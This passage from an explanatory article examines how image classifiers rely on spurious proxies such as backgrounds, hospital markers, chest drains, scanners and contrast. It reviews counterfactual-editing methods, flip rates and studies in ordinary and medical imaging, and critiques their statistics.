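Larger models are usually better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA's worst group, but size is almost unrelated to the UrbanCars score. ImageNet accuracy is also only weakly correlated with that score (0.27). Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

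Large models may also be newer and have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. This split is too even to show that size does harm. In one series of four models of increasing size, the worst-group scores were 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

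Model size may help so little because larger models get better at using context as well as at recognising cars. The correlation between size and accuracy is 0.52 when the background and the other object both agree with the car, but 0.16 when both conflict with it. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stays between 0.50 and 0.61 whichever cues conflict.

Curated training data seems to help, but not consistently. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset of about two billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone. But DFNDR-2B has improvements other than filtering, and it comes from the same paper as MobileCLIP2, the model family with the highest UrbanCars average.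 DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison, because they are filtered and unfiltered selections of equal size from the same source. Models trained on either one averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the averages were 81.1% with the filtered data and 52.7% with the unfiltered data. The averages in both comparisons also include different models, so neither fully isolates the effect of the data.

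A zero-shot score depends on both the model and its descriptions, and a developer can change the descriptions without changing the model. Sarridis and colleagues left the words "urban" and "country" out of their descriptions because a model could match those words to the scenery. They named vehicle types such as "sedan" and "truck" instead. When they repeated the tests with 80 standard sentence templates, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still weak, but with 194 models it would normally be distinguishable from zero.

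## Experiments that edit the image and watch the prediction

A gap in accuracy between two groups of images can come from any difference between the groups. To isolate a suspected proxy, an auditor can change only that feature in an image and run the classifier on both versions. The altered copy is called a counterfactual image. If nothing else has changed and the prediction is different, the classifier relied on the proxy for that image.

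In the invented hospital, the classifier did worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain, but most of those collapses were small. If the hospital could erase the drains from its 160 drained films, each collapse would stay the same size, so collapse size could not explain a fall in sensitivity. The result would apply only to patients who had drains, so the hospital would still need the 70% sensitivity from its undrained films to know how well the classifier works for patients without them.

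### The flip rate and paired counts

The flip rate is the share of images whose label changes after the edit. If $x_i$ is the original image and $x_i'$ its edited copy,

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')]$$

Suppose an auditor takes 200 pictures of birds on their usual backgrounds and moves each bird to the opposite background, with these invented results:

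| | Edited copy right | Edited copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 160 | 22 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 91% to 81%. The predicted label changes on 24 of 200 images, a flip rate of 12%. With only two labels, each change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If 12 answers had changed in each direction, the flip rate would still be 12%, but accuracy would have stayed the same.

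The uncertainty in the ten-point fall depends mainly on the two cells where the results differ, $b = 22$ and $c = 2$:

$$\text{Standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

This gives a 95% margin of 4.6 points. Two separate groups of 200 birds with the same accuracies would give a margin of 6.7 points, and matching the paired test's margin would take about 430 birds in each group, or 860 in all. Pairing helps because a bird that is hard to recognise is usually hard in both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

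### The background gap in ImageNet-9

Pasting an object onto a new scene can also confuse a classifier in ways that have nothing to do with the scene. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a control for this. They built ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test images per class. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture of the same class, and separately onto a background from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two sets:

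$$\text{Background gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{same class}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random class}}$$

Both sets contain pasted objects with rough edges, so the effect of those edges should largely cancel out. Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on the full ImageNet, and the table shows the two with the smallest and largest gaps.

| Test images | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 91.0% |
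| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 56.1% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 13.6 points |

An auditor who compared the random backgrounds with the original photographs would have reported falls of 20 and 35 points. Most of each fall also occurred when the new background came from the same class. Some of that loss may come from separating an object from the scene it fitted, but damage from cutting and pasting probably caused much of it.

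Networks trained only on the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points. Networks trained on the full ImageNet had smaller gaps, and Xiao and colleagues found that its larger number of classes or pictures explained little of the difference. When a network was trained on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across all the test sets that showed the object. This supports interpreting the gap as reliance on the background, although the network's training on pasted objects may also have contributed to the small spread.

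Subtracting the same-class score doesn't remove every effect of the editing. In the two-signal model, the classifier with a weight of 0.5 on the proxy had a gap of 14.9 points between agreeing and conflicting backgrounds. If cutting out the bird lowers the mean of the core signal from 1.5 to 0.9 in both sets, the scores become 89.5% and 64.0%, and the gap grows to 25.5 points. The classifier hasn't changed, but more of the birds are now close enough to the decision boundary for the background to change the prediction. A gap measured on damaged objects may therefore overstate how much the classifier relies on the background in ordinary photographs.

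Two other figures from Xiao and colleagues are also easy to over-read. They report that, for about 35% of images, a network trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs needs the background to classify the image correctly. They counted every image that the network classified correctly in its original form but misclassified on a random background, without subtracting errors that the pasting itself may have caused. They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, and in ordinary use an object may never appear on one that fools the classifier.

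Showing a network only the background tests whether it can extract the label from the background. Networks trained on the nine classes scored 42% to 46% on these images, where guessing would give 11%. A network trained on objects against black, which had never seen a natural background, still scored about 23%, apparently because the size of the patch that the editing left over the object gave a clue to its class.

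### Backgrounds that differ by degree

In ImageNet-9, a background either matches the object or doesn't, but a hen looks less out of place in a duck's pond than in front of a television. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes as objects become more out of place against their backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an inpainting program under human supervision, and pasted in objects from up to 918 classes. In the main experiment, they tested 35 networks on 953,862 of these composites.

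To rank the backgrounds, they used the weights that existing classifiers assign to each class. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists of final-layer weights for two classes, the distance between them is one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

They rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten classifiers, then compared the class of the pasted object with that of the object originally in the scene. Accuracy fell gradually from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 farthest in all 35 networks, by 9 to 19 points depending on the network and 14.46 points on average.

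The average fall shrank to 9.93 points when Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the position and size of the object and the difficulty of each background and each cut-out. About a third of the original figure therefore came from these other differences, mostly between cut-outs. On a separate sample of 30,000 composites, adjusting for the contrast at the pasted edges barely changed the typical slope, from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks. These are unusually thorough checks for artefacts, but they don't rule out that some objects look wrong in some scenes, for example because the light doesn't match.

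The steady decline in accuracy also depends on how one defines distance. It reappeared with distances from several independently trained image networks, but distances based on the meanings of the class names gave differently shaped curves. A person's sense of which backgrounds are strange may therefore be a poor guide to where a classifier will fail. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background.

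Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal workings of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the picture into square patches and combines information from them. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. In most of the extra errors at larger distances, few patches showed any sign of the object. An unfamiliar background can apparently stop the network from detecting the object at all, as well as suggest a competing answer.

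### CounterAnimal and errors in real photographs

Using only real photographs avoids pasted edges. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP does markedly worse on the photographs with uncommon surroundings, and researchers still treat the drop as a sign of reliance on the background, as *SwordBench* (2026) does.

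The two groups show different animals, so the comparison loses the advantage of pairing. The selection method makes this worse. According to *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), the creators first measured CLIP's accuracy and then identified the backgrounds that were common among the pictures it got wrong, so anything that makes an animal hard to recognise could put its surroundings in the uncommon group. The same paper notes that animals in this group are often so well camouflaged that people struggle to find them, while the common group tends to show them on white.

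Sorting by CLIP's mistakes also biases comparisons between models. On the project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP. Some of that advantage could arise because CLIP's errors determined which pictures were labeled hard.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tries to measure how many of the errors come from the background. The version of CLIP it examines misclassifies 32.1% of the easy photographs, which have common backgrounds, and 46.6% of the hard ones. The paper's method estimates which part of each misclassified picture led to the error.

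CLIP first turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. The method groups patches with similar lists into clusters, seven in the published examples, so that one cluster might cover a bird's body and another the water. It then blocks the network from using one cluster at a time, which avoids painting anything over the picture. If $s$ is the similarity between the picture and the description of the predicted class, and $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the cluster's importance is

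$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

These values form a heat map, a type of saliency map. The segmentation program GroundedSAM outlines the foreground, and an error counts as foreground-driven or background-driven depending on the heat map's overlap with the foreground. For foreground-driven errors, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

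Only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard photographs were background-driven. Across both sets, 60.4% of errors were confusions between similar categories, such as a jaguar mistaken for a cheetah. These percentages must be shares of the errors, because CLIP got fewer than 60.4% of the photographs wrong in each set. Background-driven errors rise from about 2.0% of all photographs in the easy set to 3.4% in the hard set. This 1.4-point increase accounts for roughly a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in accuracy.

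CounterAnimal's accuracy drop is therefore a poor measure of reliance, if the labels are right. The outlines seem good, since their overlap with existing outlines for 12,419 ImageNet pictures was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Agarwal and colleagues asked GroundedSAM to include all "foreground objects" along with the named animal, so that objects such as a bucket would count as foreground. Under this rule, an error caused by a fire hydrant beside a car, or by a chest drain, could count as foreground-driven even though the object is a proxy.

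GPT-4o receives only the names of the two classes, so it can judge that jaguars resemble cheetahs but not whether this particular jaguar was hard to identify. Background should also matter most when species look alike. CLIP may focus on the jaguar's spotted coat and still choose "cheetah" because the animal is standing in grassland. The heat map would place this error in the foreground, even though moving the same jaguar to a forest might correct it.

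### New backgrounds in COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a dataset that allows this kind of comparison. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 new settings, including a beach, a living room and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy averaged 23.78 points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals.

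The chimpanzee, sea anemone and warplane classes lost little or nothing, while alligator lizard, slug and water ouzel lost more than 50 points. Classes that lost a lot with one version of CLIP usually did so with others, although barn spider lost about 20 points with one and 80 with another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a similar pattern when it compared 89 models on pictures with and without each class's usual cues. Across pairs of models, the class-by-class gaps had an average correlation of 0.69. Results from another model can therefore give an auditor some idea of which classes to check.

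The fall of 23.78 points is the difference between results on edited pictures and on untouched originals, and the same kind of comparison overstated the effect of the background in ImageNet-9. Agarwal and colleagues told Emu2 to edit only the background, but it may also have changed the animals' markings. They could have checked by having Emu2 put each animal into a new version of its usual habitat and measuring how much accuracy fell.

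Their own labels also leave much of the fall in accuracy unexplained. CLIP got 47.8% of the edited pictures wrong, and 15.6% of these errors were labelled background-driven, or 7.5% of all the edited pictures. Even if CLIP had made no such errors before the edit, they would explain less than a third of the fall. The rest must come from damage to the objects or from background effects that the heat maps missed.

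There is some evidence that the new settings influenced the answers. CLIP often labeled pictures with a railway track "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object was unrelated to trains. Damaging the image of an animal during editing might cause many kinds of wrong answers, but it would be unlikely to cause so many train labels. Which wrong labels the model gives is therefore better evidence of the setting's influence than how many errors it makes, and the auditor can record the labels without extra work.

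In another part of COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects by generating more scenery around them. The last two columns of this table are recalculated from the published accuracies and shares of errors.

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of errors that are background-driven | Background-driven errors, all pictures | The same with shrunken objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
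| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 18.5% |

The share of a model's errors that are driven by the background can rise just because the model makes fewer errors of other kinds. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from these shares that larger models still rely heavily on the background. The share is higher for ViT-L/14 than for the smaller ViT-B/32, but the two make background-driven errors on almost the same proportion of pictures with new backgrounds, and ViT-L/14 makes fewer of them when the objects are small.

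Shrinking the objects increases these errors in every row, even though the networks are unchanged. Some pictures were expanded by a factor of eight, which leaves the object at most 28 pixels wide in a standard 224-pixel input. With so little visible detail in the object, using the background may be the best a classifier can do. The flip rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the pictures, so an auditor should measure it on objects of the same size and quality as those in the classifier's inputs in deployment.

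Instead of replacing the background, an auditor can add noise to it, which leaves the object's pixels unchanged. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to regions already identified as spurious for a class. For one background feature of loggerhead turtles, the noise cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 96.9% to 23.1%, and that of a version of CLIP from 84.6% to 30.8%. However, these percentages are based on only 65 images, and noise may lower accuracy wherever it is added. Adding the same noise to an equally large area not suspected of being spurious would show how much of the drop is specific to the background feature.

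### Medical images with the anatomy hidden

An auditor who doesn't know the proxy can hide the part of the image that should matter. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays and five findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained separate networks on full films, on films with the lungs blacked out and on films showing only the lungs. For both kinds of masked film, they made one version using the exact outline of the lungs and another using a rectangular box around them.

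They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen film with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.74 on every finding. For pneumonia, where these networks did worst, a simple model using only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60.

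These networks were trained on films with the lungs hidden, so their scores show that the rest of the film contains information about the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on ordinary films uses it. To test this, Sourget and colleagues gave masked films to the networks trained on full films. On all five findings, those networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the exact lung area visible, some scores were close to chance.

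Either proxies outside the lungs or the masking itself could explain this result. The networks were trained on full films, not lungs on a black background, and the sharp edges created by masking may have disrupted their predictions. Masking by anatomy also doesn't separate core features from proxies cleanly. An enlarged heart lies mostly outside the lung outlines, and effusion can show at their edges, so a network may legitimately use those areas. Performance recovered as Sourget and colleagues gradually widened the visible area around the lungs, which is consistent with either explanation.

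A radiology resident with five years of experience read masked films. Among 35 cases with the lungs hidden, the resident identified the condition in two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still in view. This makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary medical signs outside the lungs, although a network might detect real signs of disease that a person can't see.

The same masks gave reassuring results for networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. Doctors judge glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on full photographs had an AUC of 0.68, and those given only the disc had 0.78. Hiding the disc with a mask of its exact outline gave an AUC of 0.58, and hiding it with a box gave 0.44, both near chance. On these scores alone, an auditor would probably conclude that the networks used the right part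 of the eye.

Networks trained on photographs masked to show only the optic disc may have been using the wrong property of the disc. The size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc is a sign of glaucoma, but disc size alone is not. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones, the AUC of these disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks evidently responded to the disc's apparent size. That could harm some patients more than others, since typical disc size varies between populations. The experiment doesn't show that networks trained on full photographs have the same fault, because only the masked photographs had a sharp black edge marking the disc's size.

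The collection was also small, with 1,345 photographs, and an AUC of 0.68 is too low for much use. On full films from another collection, the chest networks trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, as one would expect if they had learned proxies peculiar to the first collection. But the networks trained on lungs alone scored only 0.51 to 0.67, so poor results on another collection don't identify which networks learned a proxy.

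### Proxies that are part of the object

The size of the optic disc is hard to edit because changing it also changes either the cup or the ratio between the two. Gender in CelebA is similarly hard to edit. An editing program that makes a blond woman look like a man may also shorten or darken her hair, and a classifier that then predicts "not blond" may be right.

Generative models can be used to attempt such edits, and researchers have tested products in use with generated skin images. Sourget and colleagues describe a medical editing tool that takes a written instruction, a region to change and a region to keep. Blending with a generative model can also look more natural than pasting, which is why *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes ImageNet-D, a dataset made this way, as more realistic than the older cut-and-paste collections.

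A realistic edit can still be a bad test of a classifier. Pasting leaves a visible seam but can preserve every pixel of the object, while a generative model may hide the seam by redrawing part of the object. The generative model may also add details based on associations in its training data. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting for this reason, noting that a model filling a hole in a picture of a flower might put an insect there. Similarly, if a model used to remove chest drains from X-rays had learned that lungs without drains are usually healthy, it might also erase some of the lung collapse. The classifier would then be right to change its answer, but the auditor would wrongly count the change as evidence that it relies on the drain.

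An auditor can partly address this by having someone who doesn't know which films were edited diagnose both versions, then dropping the pairs in which the diagnosis changes. The auditor can also make a sham edit, such as removing and redrawing a patch of ribs the size of the drain, and compare how often each edit changes the classifier's answer. If removing the drain changes 12% of the answers and the sham edit changes 9%, most of the apparent reliance on the drain could come from the editing itself. Neither check can confirm that the edit preserved details that a network can detect but a radiologist can't.

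## Studies of proxies in real image collections

Real image collections contain proxies that researchers did not add. To study one, researchers can look for images in which the proxy appears without its usual label, or the label without the proxy. They can also choose test images so that the proxy no longer predicts the label. Both methods avoid the damage that editing an image can cause, but the images being compared also differ in other ways. Most of the detailed studies use medical images, partly because hospitals record detailed information about each patient and image.

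### Hospital identity in pneumonia detection

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

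A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources. A rule that ignored the films and simply ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. The proportions explain why the rule does so well. About 91.5% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of the films without it. If a tie counts as half a success, the rule's AUC is

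$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86$$

The table gives the AUC of three networks on different test films.

| Training films | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on both sources does about as well as the one trained only on that hospital's films, so its much higher pooled score must come mainly from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but this network still had the highest score of the three networks there. The fall is evidence that 0.931 overstated how well the network recognises pneumonia, not that training on both hospitals made it worse.

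A second experiment varied the strength of the proxy. The researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 on films from those two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

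Covering one marker would probably not have kept the network from detecting the hospital. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of films from Mount Sinai and NIH. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film, but much of the rest of the film also revealed the hospital. On NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 squares in the network's final map indicated the right hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each square draws on a wider area of the film, so this doesn't prove that every patch identifies the hospital.

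A classifier trained for one hospital can still rely on proxies. Within Mount Sinai, another network correctly separated all 6,254 portable films by whether they were taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the films by hand.

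### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The chest drain in the invented hospital comes from a real case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the same NIH films, a public collection known as ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then checked the collapsed lungs in the test set for drains and found them in 80% of cases.

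The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. These figures are not quite consistent, because the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or 0.91, if all three were calculated with the same films showing no collapse. Even so, the gap of 0.17 between cases with and without drains is too large to dismiss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that precision fell from 0.90 with drains to 0.60 without, but this adds little evidence because precision tends to be lower in any group with fewer true cases.

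Smaller collapses among the undrained cases might explain the gap, as in the invented hospital. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives better evidence that networks rely on drains. The models it examined gave a collapsed lung higher confidence scores when a drain was present, among both men and women, and among patients with and without the condition. The size of the collapse can't explain the difference among patients who don't have one. But some of those patients may have had a small remaining collapse that the label missed, so the comparison is still weaker evidence than removing the drain from a film and changing nothing else.

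The labels may also have directly encouraged reliance on the proxy. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels in ChestX-ray14 belong to films taken after treatment. If the lung has re-expanded by then, the drain may be the only visible trace of the illness, and a network that answers "collapsed lung" is marked correct even though a radiologist looking at the lung would reject that answer. The paper's main test was therefore repeated on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each collapse. The outlines confirm that a collapse is present in the image, although they don't remove the correlation between drains and collapsed lungs.

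### Scanner and care variables in hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had records of 5 patient traits and 14 details of the patient's care, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Their image classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The care details available when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

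To find out why the classifier succeeded, the researchers changed which films were in the test set without editing the films themselves. They matched each of 207 films showing a fracture with a fracture-free film from the patient who was most similar on a given list of variables. After this matching, the listed variables should no longer predict fracture, so a classifier that had relied on them should lose accuracy.

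| Films without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and care variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is no better than guessing. A study that matched only on age and sex, as some do, would have found almost nothing wrong. Matching leaves the fracture visible in the image, so a classifier that recognizes fractures should still find it. Badgeley and colleagues confirmed this with a fracture detector an Australian team had built earlier. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although fewer variables had been recorded for matching.

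Differences between the two classifiers affect how far the first result generalises. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each film to 299 pixels across, reduced the network's output to ten numbers and fitted a simple model to those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. A thin fracture line was unlikely to survive this process, but the scanner's signature easily did. The Australian team had twice as many training examples, cropped each film to the hip and kept it at 1,024 pixels. The collapse to 0.52 therefore shows that a weak classifier can get a respectable score from proxies alone, but it isn't evidence that fracture detectors generally work this way.

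Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, cite it as a case of scanner identity predicting fractures with perfect accuracy, but the perfect score in the original study was for identifying the scanner from the film.

### Contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 films

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers assembled training sets by combining chest X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays from elsewhere. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published studies used a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five for their images without COVID-19. A network could then do well by distinguishing adults from small children.

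Differences between sources can be much harder to see. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested whether contrast or sharpness alone could separate the classes in several collections. They split 46,894 normal films at random and altered the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only contrast, because neither half showed disease. They trained another network, or "detective", on sharpness in the same way. Before using the detectives, they checked that both scored near chance on a carefully collected set of COVID-19 films and perfectly after the difference was added artificially.

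The first two columns of numbers show how well the detectives separated films with and without COVID-19. The last column gives the AUC of an actual COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx, a widely used public collection that computer scientists put together.

| Collection | Contrast alone | Sharpness alone | COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
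| BIMCV (11 Spanish hospitals) | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

A second classifier was trained on films that Henry Ford Health had collected from the same hospitals over the same months for both classes. Its AUC was 0.78 on its own test films and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the other three collections. An auditor who saw only the scores on internal test films would have chosen the other classifier, which had a perfect score.

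The detectives measure a correlation in the data, so they don't prove that the COVIDx classifier used contrast or sharpness. Other differences between the sources could have contributed to its failure elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also slightly overstate their findings when they call the other three collections free of these shortcuts, because the contrast score of 0.56 for BIMCV and the sharpness score of 0.45 for MIDRC are small but distinguishable from chance.

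The contrast detective separated real films from films generated by the model RoentGen with an AUC equivalent to 0.95. An auditor who compares a classifier's outputs on real and generated films may therefore be measuring its response to contrast, even if the generated films look convincing.

### Race and other demographic proxies

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

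The researchers tested several explanations, and none accounted for much of the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model using age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Removing bone-density information made almost no difference. A single ninth of the image was usually enough for nearly the same accuracy, so the signal was not confined to one part of the film. Networks could still predict race from films filtered so heavily that a person could not recognise any anatomy.

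*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a different conclusion for echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Networks predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less well and did not generalise well between institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. This makes it more plausible that some unrecorded characteristic also explains the earlier X-ray finding, but it doesn't overturn that finding, because ultrasound may contain less information about race than X-rays do.

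A network can learn race from an X-ray, but a classifier trained to find disease doesn't necessarily use it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC, a collection from Boston, to detect four targets, including an enlarged heart and "no finding". For each model, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could read race, sex or age from its internal features, and how much the rate of missed illness differed between pairs of groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Models whose features revealed more about a demographic trait tended to have larger disparities, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples they report. The models were trained with different settings, though, and a setting might affect both quantities without one causing the other.

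Methods designed to remove demographic proxies worked well on the Boston images. With standard training, the rate of missed cases of an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Methods such as GroupDRO could close this gap with a similar AUC. However, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error between groups tended to have larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies.

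The improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic trait, and checked whether models with small disparities in Boston also had small disparities elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models with the smallest disparities in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were between 0 and 0.5. Overall AUC, by contrast, transferred well in every case.

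A correlation that is positive in 11 of 16 combinations gives a developer some reason to try these methods, but not to trust a result from one hospital. The evidence on race is more limited because only two of the six collections record it, so every transfer result for race depends on a single new site. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose features encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new sites, so this measure may be a better guide than a small disparity at the original site.

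The problem persists in more recent models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a leading chest X-ray model on five public collections and found larger demographic disparities than among radiologists. The model missed more illness in women, younger patients and Black patients. However, *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering images during training made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

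In 2026, Cajas and colleagues applied 13 tests to seven image networks on films from Stanford. Between six and eight of the tests detected information about sex, but this count overstates the evidence because three of the 13 always give a positive result, even on random data with no such information. Of the other ten, three to five detected it. The tests also gave identical patterns for age and race in every network, which suggests that they are too coarse to distinguish the two.

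### Proxies in ordinary photographs

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for features that trigger a label when the object is missing. For example, a classifier could label a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in it. Such an error is direct evidence of reliance on a spurious feature, since the picture contains no core feature that could justify the label. Worst-group accuracy would usually not reveal this reliance, because a standard test set labels every picture with an object that is present.

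Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for proxies in a wider range of tasks. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 11,225 that GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o then judged that 1,717 of its errors came from spurious cues, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, the model says it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, although the sun is out.

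For each of the 194 questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue. The resulting benchmark has 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with its original question and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue. The table shows some of the scores, where guessing would give 40.7%.

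| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Random questions from the same sources |
|---|---|---|---|
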